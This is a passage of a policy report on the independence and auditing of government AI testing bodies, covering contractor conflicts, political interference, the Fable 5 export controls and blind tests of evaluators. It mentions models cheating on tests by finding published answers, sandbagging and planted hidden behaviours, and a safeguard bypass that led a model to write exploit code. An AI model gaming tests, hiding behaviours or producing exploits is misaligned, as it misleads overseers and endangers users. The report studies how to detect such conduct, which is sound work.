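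Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. Their score on dual-use tasks rose from about 32 per cent without a model to about 48 per cent with one. This is better evidence of danger than a model's score alone, because it measures how much the model helps a person. But the announcement does not give the number of participants, so readers cannot judge how certain the 16-point gain is. Doing better on study tasks also does not show that someone could make a weapon.

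#### Who owns Scale, and who buys from it

Four months after Scale signed the agreement, Meta, which develops its own AI models, invested $14.3 billion in Scale. Meta's stake is 49 per cent and carries no votes, according to Estrada (2026) in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*. Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chairs its board and is also Meta's chief AI officer. Scale's customers include Meta, the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War.

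Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it in 2025 but decided to cut ties after news of Scale's deal with Meta, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so months earlier and that Meta's investment had not influenced the decision, according to CNBC's *Scale AI not winding down following Meta deal* (2025). Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported concern that Meta could learn about its rivals' development work through Scale.

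Scale still sells to other developers. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) said its data supported model development at "many of the major frontier labs", but did not name them. In December its chief executive spoke of deepening that work (Scale AI, *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer*, 2026). Dina reported in July that Scale also expects its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months (*Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, 2026). That might make Scale less dependent on sales to AI laboratories, but Meta would still own its stake.

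#### What this means for tests of rivals

There is no public evidence that Scale designed DualChem to favour Meta. The government chose the subject, and its specialists influenced the scope and the types of question. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Wang's two jobs are a more serious problem, because he is responsible for Meta's AI and also chairs Scale, which tests Meta's competitors.

If Scale handled a rival's unreleased model, the rival would reasonably worry that Meta might learn what the model could do. Scale could separate its government testing staff from everyone else, but its chair would still have a strong interest in what those staff found. The center can avoid most of this risk by taking the questions from Scale and running the tests itself.

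The test questions also need to stay out of training data. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company kept them away from models so that the results would be trustworthy. But a company that both keeps a secret test and sells training data to developers could spoil the test by accident. A chemist who wrote questions for DualChem might later write similar ones for a customer's training data, and that customer's model would then score higher without being better at chemistry.

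The center's own chemists should write a second, smaller set of questions that Scale never sees. The center would have good reason to investigate if models from Meta or Scale's other customers did much better on Scale's questions than on the center's, while other models did not. Contracts should also require Scale to disclose which AI developers buy from it, and let the center end the work if Scale's ownership changes. The last term is necessary because a contractor can develop a conflict of interest within months, as Meta's investment shows.

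Scale AI argues that it should run the government's tests because developers have too much control over what gets tested and disclosed. The complaint is fair, but a firm that depends on sales to developers has a similar problem. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues had already warned of perverse incentives and too little independence among evaluators in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), and their list of outside evaluators included Scale. One partial remedy is for someone other than the developer to assign the evaluator.

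### The Boeing 737 MAX

US aircraft certification is a well-documented case of a government relying on the companies it checks. Congress allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. This gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

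A 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general traced the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS more powerful without sending the FAA certification documents that explained the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. A congressional investigation, also in 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 of employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

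The FAA could have demanded the missing documents, but a legal right of access, like the one in the earlier example, is of little use to an evaluator that does not know what has changed. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. An AI testing agreement should similarly require the company to report any important change made after testing begins.

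Unlike the FAA, AISI and the US center run their own tests rather than appointing employees of OpenAI or Anthropic to run them on the government's behalf. The FAA approves aircraft designs and can ground a fleet, while neither AI evaluator can stop a release. AI evaluators also have much less to draw on than the FAA, which had detailed standards and decades of accident investigations, and they have to consider deliberate misuse by criminals as well as accidents.

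The gradual growth in delegation is the part most likely to recur in AI testing. A short-staffed evaluator might accept a company's chemistry results during one busy month, then do the same for biology, until most of its report comes from tests it didn't run. It could guard against this by stating whether it, a contractor or the company produced each published result, and by reporting every year how the share from each has changed.

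## Conflicts of interest inside government

A government evaluator can face pressure to reach a convenient result even if it hires nobody from AI companies and writes all its own tests. Its government promotes the AI industry, buys the industry's products, wants them to beat foreign ones and may want to exploit the weaknesses that testers find. Governments have legitimate reasons to do all of these things, but it is risky for an official responsible for one of them to also control what the evaluator may conclude or publish.

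### Promoter, buyer, rival and user of weaknesses

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees the US center and also promotes the companies it tests. When his department lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model at the end of June 2026, he wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official with both roles may read an ambiguous result as good news, or press testers to finish before a launch.

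Britain has the same conflict. On 14 February 2025, the day AISI took its present name, its parent ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July the ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI covering investment in Britain, government use of AI and sharing technical information with AISI. A minister who wants a company to build a data centre may not welcome a report that the company's safeguards are poor.

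A government that buys AI models can be biased for or against them. A department that has already given a model to thousands of staff will not want to learn that attackers can easily hijack it, while a department in dispute with a supplier may welcome a bad result. When the General Services Administration (GSA) enlisted the US center's help with procurement in March 2026, it was also drafting contract terms that would require suppliers to allow their technology to be used for "any lawful Government purpose", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A similar demand had led to Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and then a governmentwide ban on the company. The draft terms would let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety, and the GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it would publish the results.

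The government also wants to start using these models quickly. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced ones "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Rivalry with other states affects comparisons between domestic and foreign models, as the dispute over the center's DeepSeek report showed. It can also affect how much time testers get. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, calls for American cybersecurity work to enhance "global AI dominance." An official with that goal will see each extra week of testing as a week lost to China. Trump called off the first signing of the order over such worries.

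The fourth role belongs mainly to intelligence agencies. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign computers through flaws unknown to the software's makers. If it reports a flaw, the maker fixes it and the NSA loses a tool. In 2017 former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Hackers published the NSA's tool that April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of England's NHS trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many hospitals had not installed it.

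AI testing will force governments to choose more often between disclosing software flaws and keeping them secret, because a model that is good at hacking can find many flaws quickly. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a role in forming a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws and coordinates fixes. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as covering both defensive and offensive uses of AI. No public evidence shows that the NSA has kept back a flaw found through AI testing, but the order has no rule for what happens if the agency wants to. The US government and the British intelligence agency GCHQ have each published a procedure for such decisions, and both allow the government to keep a flaw secret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI with the Zero Energy range, is part of GCHQ.

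### The NSA's double role

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the benchmark for dangerous cyber capability, and its director makes the final decision on which models count as covered frontier models. Suppose three models score 48, 57 and 63 on the secret benchmark. A threshold of 50 would cover two of them, and a threshold of 60 would cover only one. If the director chose the threshold after seeing the scores, outsiders couldn't tell whether the choice was based on the danger or on which company made the model that scored 57.

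The NSA also gains from covering more models, because the government can then ask for early access to them. An agency that wants to study powerful hacking tools therefore has an incentive to set the threshold for coverage low, while officials who want quick launches have an incentive to favor a high one, regardless of how dangerous the models are.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in June that a developer cannot decline the label, even though it can decline to hand over a model (Breaking Defense, 2026).

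The Federation of American Scientists objects to the double role mainly because it leaves nobody else with the right expertise to catch a mistake. This is a stronger argument than suspicion of the NSA's motives, because honest testers also make mistakes. For example, AISI misconfigured the network in Zero Energy, though it had no apparent reason to do so.

The NSA knows more than almost any civilian body about how skilled attackers work, which is a good reason to involve it. Ropes & Gray points out that the order gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian one such as NIST. NIST could more easily explain its decision in public but would need the NSA's help to make it. The NSA could measure what a model can do, and NIST could then decide whether the result meets a threshold NIST had set beforehand.

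The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026 by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would move partly in that direction. The Commerce Department would write the rules, in coordination with the NSA and others, and the NSA would review the models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that reviews would be compulsory, would last 30 days with a possible 30-day extension, and would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. The NSA would be less dominant in setting the standard but much more powerful in applying it, so its interest in keeping useful flaws secret would matter more.

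### Arguments over secrecy

Critics from different political traditions have objected to the secrecy. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that government testing is meant to give the public a second opinion on whether a company's safety claims are sound. It should also help a business using the model work out, if something goes wrong, whether the model was faulty or the business set it up badly. A secret evaluation does neither, and outsiders may suspect that an approved company had friends in the White House and that a rejected one had enemies there.

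A secret test can still find a flaw that the company then fixes, so Londoño goes too far when he concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But he is right that such a framework cannot reassure anyone who does not already trust the government.

Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press) that the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and provides no route for freedom of information requests. By contrast, drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can examine.

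Her legal point needs qualifying because an executive order cannot cancel the Freedom of Information Act or take away powers that Congress has given its auditors. But the act exempts properly classified records, so a journalist who requested the benchmark would almost certainly be refused.

Hickok also gives the best argument for a classified benchmark, which is that a public one would show hostile hackers which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Two other good arguments are that the tasks may contain working attacks and that the NSA would contribute much less of what it knows to a public test. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding model details and threat information could become targets, which is a reason for officials to be discreet about where and how they store that information.

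These arguments all concern the contents of the tests, so they do not justify hiding who must be tested, who decides or how an organisation qualifies for early access. A small developer could use a definition such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help" to decide whether to call the government, and a foreign hacker would learn nothing useful from it. Londoño makes a similar distinction, which the table extends to other kinds of information.

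| Information | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, working attacks and unfixed flaws | No | Attackers could use them, and developers could train on them |
| The exact threshold score | Probably not | A developer could aim just below it |
| A description of the capabilities that make a model "covered" | Yes | Developers need to know whether the framework applies to them |
| Criteria for early-access organisations | Yes | A rejected applicant cannot challenge a decision without them |
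| The official who decides, and how to appeal | Yes | Secrecy here protects officials, not security |
| Models reviewed, dates and level of access | Yes, after release | Readers can see which companies took part and how thorough the tests were |
| Results for each model | A summary, once urgent fixes are in place | Customers need the conclusion but not the method of attack |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write and publish the early-access criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. This would be easy to do without changing the classified benchmark.

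### The US center in 2026

The removal of the center's director shows how much control a government has over its evaluator. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lost the job after four days. Transformer reported that the White House removed him and that observers attributed this partly to White House hostility to Anthropic. The removal is well established, but the motive is less certain because Transformer did not identify anyone who vouched for it.

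Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. This comes from an unnamed Commerce official who spoke to The Information, a news website whose report CNA carried in October. In May, the department removed a section of its website about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

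In June, days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer and Hickok both describe this, but neither identifies who gave the instruction or why. In July, NIST still published its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One exception does not establish that the government has a policy of publishing only the faults of foreign models, but such a policy would use the evaluator for promotion, even if every published number were correct.

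Fall resigned in July after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on the 20th, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head. Fall's resignation is not by itself evidence of pressure. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

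In October the White House took a larger part in AI policy. Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. The White House also planned to move three senior officials from the center and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report that CNA carried on 12 October. The report relied on an unnamed White House official and did not name the three.

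On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The two reports are consistent but describe different arrangements. Asking a whole team to report informally is harder to observe or challenge than transferring three people. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

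Cairncross then lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, quoted a person familiar with the change as saying Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. The administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, but she could not act in the post while awaiting Senate confirmation. On 23 November a White House official said Clayton would fill it temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the reporting arrangement survived the change, staff from a civilian testing center would answer partly to Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

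### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the government forced an AI company to withdraw two models from the market. The episode is evidence of how much weight officials give technical findings when they make a serious decision.

Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon's interests are mixed because it invests in Anthropic and also makes competing models.

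On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. According to Cyber Security News, the department relied partly on a provision of law covering emerging technologies, which had never before been used against an AI model already on sale.

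Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on Fable 5, ending what Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* called an 18-day standoff.

The dispute started with a technical finding from Amazon, not from the government's evaluator. The center seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concluded that this work had little influence. It attributed the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

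The government's stated reasons were not very technical. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official later blamed a loss of trust and the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. It would be fair to be concerned if a company refused to fix a flaw, but that concern is a judgement about the company's conduct, not a measurement of the model.

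If the flaw itself justified the ban, other models with the same flaw should have faced similar treatment. Anthropic and a group of prominent cybersecurity experts argued that less powerful models had the same flaw, as CIO Dive reported, yet the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The government could plausibly reply that the same bypass is more dangerous in a more capable model, but officials would need to show how much more dangerous, and they published no such comparison. Ma (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen Amazon's research said it was not designed for offensive purposes.

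The center's tests mattered more at the end. Anthropic trained a new filter, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* claims that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The center examined the safeguards before the department lifted the controls. But Anthropic says the center's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, their assessment is hard to reconcile with the ban, because the department imposed it while the old safeguards were in place.

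Anthropic may have chosen the most flattering part of a longer assessment. Because the center had stopped publishing its reports, the public had to learn the government's finding from the company being tested.

Based on the public evidence, a technical finding triggered the ban and a technical fix helped end it, but the center's measurements were probably not the deciding factor in either decision. Classified evidence could change that judgement.

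### Closeness and distance

The Fable episode is a good argument for moving the center closer to the White House, because the people making the decision worked apart from the center's staff who could judge the flaw. The Associated Press reported another argument, that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

This argument is weaker on money than on influence. Congress sets the center's appropriation, which stayed at $10 million, and a senior White House official can only ask for more. Influence is easier to gain, but it depends on particular people and can disappear quickly. Cairncross was out of his job less than six weeks after the report that the center's officials would answer to him.

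Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued to the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter, with the secrecy and executive discretion this involves, pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The White House could also influence evaluations without telling testers to soften a result, because testers who answer to it may never be asked to test subjects it would rather avoid.

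Distance has a cost too. A technically excellent report that reaches ministers after they have decided protects nobody.

The best arrangement would separate advice from testing. A few of the center's experts could work beside decision-makers and explain results as they arrive, while the people who choose the tests and sign the reports stay at NIST. Moving three officials to the White House could produce something like this if they gave up control of the tests. Otherwise, the White House would be running the evaluations. Losing three senior people would also seriously hurt a center that may have only about 30 staff.

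### AISI inside its ministry

AISI shows that a government evaluator can be close to those in power and still publish. It is part of a ministry that courts AI companies, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and that AISI has more influence across government than the US center does.

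AISI has nevertheless named the makers when publishing its results on American models, and in July 2026 it published a detailed account of its own failures. This may be partly because most leading models come from American companies, so a bad result does less harm to British industry. The main complication is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. AISI's independence would face a harder test if it found something damaging about a company that was about to announce a large investment in Britain.

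AISI's openness also lasts only as long as ministers allow it. No statute requires AISI to publish, and a new minister could stop its reports as quickly as the American administration stopped the center's.

### Fixed terms, protected budgets and a duty to publish

A fixed term for the director would help only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from the post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect senior officials from dismissal. Congress probably has more freedom to protect an official appointed by a department head, and under H.R. 9363 the Commerce Secretary would appoint the center's director. Such protection might have kept Burns in the job, but it would not have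 kept Fall, who resigned.

A protected budget, such as money that Congress guarantees for several years at once, would stop officials from quietly cutting an evaluator's funding after an unwelcome report. It would also encourage specialists to join, but it would make it harder for Congress to cut funding for an evaluator that was doing poor work. A protected budget would have prevented almost nothing that happened to the center in 2026, when it kept its $10 million but lost two directors and its freedom to publish.

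A duty to publish would directly address the June halt, but the lack of transparency predates the Trump administration's decision. The center's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. H.R. 9363 would not solve this problem, because companies could still block the release of information they supplied.

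A stronger law would require a short unclassified summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release. The summary would name the version tested, what access the testers had, how long they tested it and the main results. An official who wanted to withhold part of the summary would have to sign a public notice giving the legal reason. The center could delay publishing details of a flaw that hadn't been fixed, but only until a set date.

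A duty to publish might lead some companies to stop submitting models, and a cautious official could fill the summary with vague phrases. The law could reduce the vagueness by requiring the number of attempts and successes for each main test. Officials could also avoid an embarrassing report by cancelling the test, so the center would need to list the models that companies offered and it turned down. Even with these weaknesses, the duty deserves priority over the other two protections because it is cheap and would make political interference visible within weeks.

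## How an evaluator's work can be rechecked

If a government evaluator had to publish its conclusions, the public could read them but would not know whether they were right. The evaluator may miss its own mistakes or prefer not to mention them. An outside reviewer has to look for them, and can only use the records the evaluator has kept.

### What an auditor would examine

| Question | What might have gone wrong | Records the auditor needs |
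|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator choose the right risks? | It skipped a danger because it had no expert, or because an official preferred not to look | The risk model, the tests it considered and dropped, and its reasons |
| Did the tests measure those risks? | A chemistry quiz measured memory, not the ability to help in a laboratory | Human experts' scores, proof that each task is solvable, the scoring rules |
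| Were the runs sound? | A tool broke, the company sent the wrong version, or somebody left out awkward runs | Complete logs, the exact model version, all settings, a list of discarded runs |
| Did the conclusions follow? | The report claimed too much, or somebody softened it | Every draft, the statistical code, comments from the company and from officials |
| Were secrets and systems safe? | A tester saw secrets without needing to, or an agent reached the internet | Access lists, network settings, monitoring alerts, incident reports |

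A test plan fixed in advance helps with most of these questions, because it shows what the evaluator intended to do before it knew the results. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work on the model. The plan covers the risk model, tasks, scoring and headline claims the institute expects to make.

The plan leaves out the final prompts, tools and settings because testers have to adjust those once they have the model. This is sensible, but bias can most easily enter during these adjustments. If a model scores badly, testers who expected it to be weak may stop adjusting immediately, while those who expected it to be strong may keep going for another week. An auditor would therefore want a dated record of every adjustment and the score that followed it.

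*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, asks auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it. A government evaluator should do the same, and its record should include comments from its own officials and ministers as well as from the company.

A good record also shows what the testers could not see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research and found none. It disclosed that its testers could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Because of this disclosure, an auditor would know to give the finding less weight for GPT-5.

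### Re-analysing the logs

A log records what the model wrote, which tools it used, what the tools returned and how the evaluator scored the attempt. Re-analysis is the cheapest way to recheck a test because the reviewers don't need the model. They would:

1. compare the logs with the test plan and ask about any missing runs
2. score a random sample again without seeing the original scores
3. read some runs in full, especially failures, to learn why they ended as they did
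4. recalculate the statistics and check that the logs support each claim in the report.

A joint exercise by nine members of an international network of government AI institutes illustrates the third step. The institutes gave two models 79 hacking puzzles from a public set called Intercode and used a language model to scan the logs for problems. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent tried to open a missing, corrupted or wrongly formatted file in about half the runs. The scan also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the 40 or so hardest tasks. Some of those tasks may have been hard because the practice computers were faulty, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

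Reading a log can also show that a model succeeded by cheating, such as by finding a published answer instead of solving the task. This is common enough that the US center has written about it on its NIST-hosted research blog.

The second step matters because evaluators often use one model to score another. In a different part of the joint exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely, and people then judged the same cases. One model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually too lenient. The people could see the models' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. Reviewers in an audit should score each case before they see the model's verdict.

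Re-analysis cannot reveal a danger that nobody tested for, whether better prompts would have drawn out more ability, or whether the company later released a different version. A dishonest evaluator could delete a run before anyone reviewed it, although software that numbers every run and sends a copy to another organisation would make this difficult.

### Repeating the tests

A second team can find mistakes that don't show up in the first team's logs. It should receive the same version of the model and the same test plan, but not the first team's results. Before it starts, both teams should agree on how large a difference in their results would matter. If the results differ by more than that, the teams trace the difference to a setting, a tool or chance.

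Having a second team rerun the test would catch a badly configured network in one laboratory, a lucky series of runs or a team that is poor at prompting, but not an error in the test itself, because both teams would get the same wrong answer. So the second team should also write a few tests of its own for the same risk.

The main obstacle to rechecking an evaluation is getting the model that was tested. By the time an auditor arrives, the company may have changed or withdrawn it, so testing agreements should require the company to keep the tested version for a year or two. Anyone can repeat a test of an open model such as DeepSeek's, so those evaluations are the easiest to start with.

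#### What the international exercises found

The network behind the joint exercise began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has ten members, including AISI and the US center. It ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The third covered AI agents.

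In the cyber part of the third exercise, AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia tested the same two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used Intercode and Cybench, a harder set of 40 puzzles. All three started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | What happened |
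|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | This made by far the largest difference. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Temperature, a setting that makes answers more or less random | Higher settings hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F |
| Token limit, doubled to 5 million | Success hardly changed |
| Wording of the instructions | No statistically clear effect |
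| Removing one tool | No statistically clear effect, and the models usually found a way around the loss |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

The temperature result is a warning for anyone who repeats a test, because two teams using different temperature settings could disagree in good faith about Model E while agreeing about Model F. The testing teams suspected that temperature had less effect on Model F because other settings limited how varied its answers could be.

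Chance also had a large effect on individual tasks. Model F had a mix of successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, and Model E did on 39. Two teams that each tried every puzzle once could have disagreed about many of them without either making a mistake. Averages over dozens of puzzles vary less than results on single puzzles, which is why five attempts at each were nearly as informative as ten. A single long exercise such as The Last Ones has no other tasks to average over.

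The exercise did not measure how often two government laboratories reach different answers. The teams chose a statistical model that accounted for the puzzles, the AI model and the settings, but not for which institute ran the test. A future exercise could measure this with fairly few resources if every institute ran identical tests and sealed its results before seeing anyone else's.

An institute can also take part in a joint evaluation without being able to check its results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them for the third exercise, but the paper found no record of it running a model. A partner that only writes tasks improves the test but cannot catch a mistake in how the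 leaders ran it. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the teams used the US center's version of Cybench.

### Blind proficiency tests

Crime laboratories have tried to measure mistakes more directly by slipping cases with known answers into analysts' work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began doing this in 2015. Its quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a case and send it through the police property room like any other. They might submit blood with a known alcohol level under a false name. Police officers allow their names to be used on the requests. The center aims for these cases to make up about 5 per cent of each section's monthly work.

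*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the staff submitted 973 blind test cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, and one because the fired evidence looked "too clean". The center gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and charged them $1 for a wrong guess, so that they would report their suspicions and the staff could improve the fakes.

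The programme was inexpensive. Most sections spent almost nothing on supplies in 2018, though the blood samples cost nearly $29,000. Staff cost more than supplies, and Hundl and colleagues suggest a laboratory needs at least two people working on the programme full time.

A perfect score in 901 cases is less impressive than it sounds, because the laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as an answer when the evidence is poor. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 determinations (40 per cent), and in 74 per cent of comparisons of items from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately included difficult items, so this caution was often right. But an AI evaluator could also avoid errors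 by calling every hard case uncertain, so a blind test has to count uncertain answers separately.

#### A blind test for an AI evaluator

In a blind test of an AI evaluator, an outside organiser would plant a fault in some models, such as a safeguard that fails for one kind of request. A harmless stand-in can replace the dangerous subject. The test would then run as follows:

1. The organiser writes down the right answer for each model and has a separate team confirm it.
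2. It mixes the faulty models with sound ones, and they reach the evaluator through the usual channel.
3. The evaluator tests them and reports as it normally would.
4. The organiser compares the reports with the answers, and only then reveals which models were part of the test.

The confirmation in the first step matters because a model may not clearly show the behaviour planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with planted hidden behaviours for other researchers to test their methods on. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models, and only seven showed the planted behaviour clearly enough to pass. An evaluator that reported nothing wrong with the other six might have been right. Houston had the same problem on a smaller scale when its own staff contaminated a cocaine sample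 with methamphetamine and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

Suppose the organiser sends 20 models with confirmed faults and the evaluator catches 18. The detection rate is 90 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the evaluator might be missing almost a third of such faults.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 90 per cent of faults, the evaluator would need to catch 29 in a row. If its true rate were exactly 90 per cent, it would catch 28 in a row with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 per cent, and 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, which is the first figure below 5 per cent. Each miss considerably increases the number of faults the test needs.

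| Faults missed | Faulty models needed to show a rate above 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

An evaluator that declared every model faulty would pass this test, so the organiser must include sound models to measure false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor examined answers from an ordinary model with no planted trait. The auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 8 per cent of the time when the model was given one set of instructions, and about half the time with two others. Human testers also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a small blind exercise led by AISI researchers. In its first phase, the testers judged only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, though five models are too few to estimate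 a detection rate.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 5 of 100 real models had a serious fault, an evaluator that caught 90 per cent of faults but also flagged 10 per cent of sound models would raise about 14 alarms, and only four or five would be correct. Companies would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent, the evaluator would have to clear 29 sound models without a mistake, which brings the whole test to 58 models.

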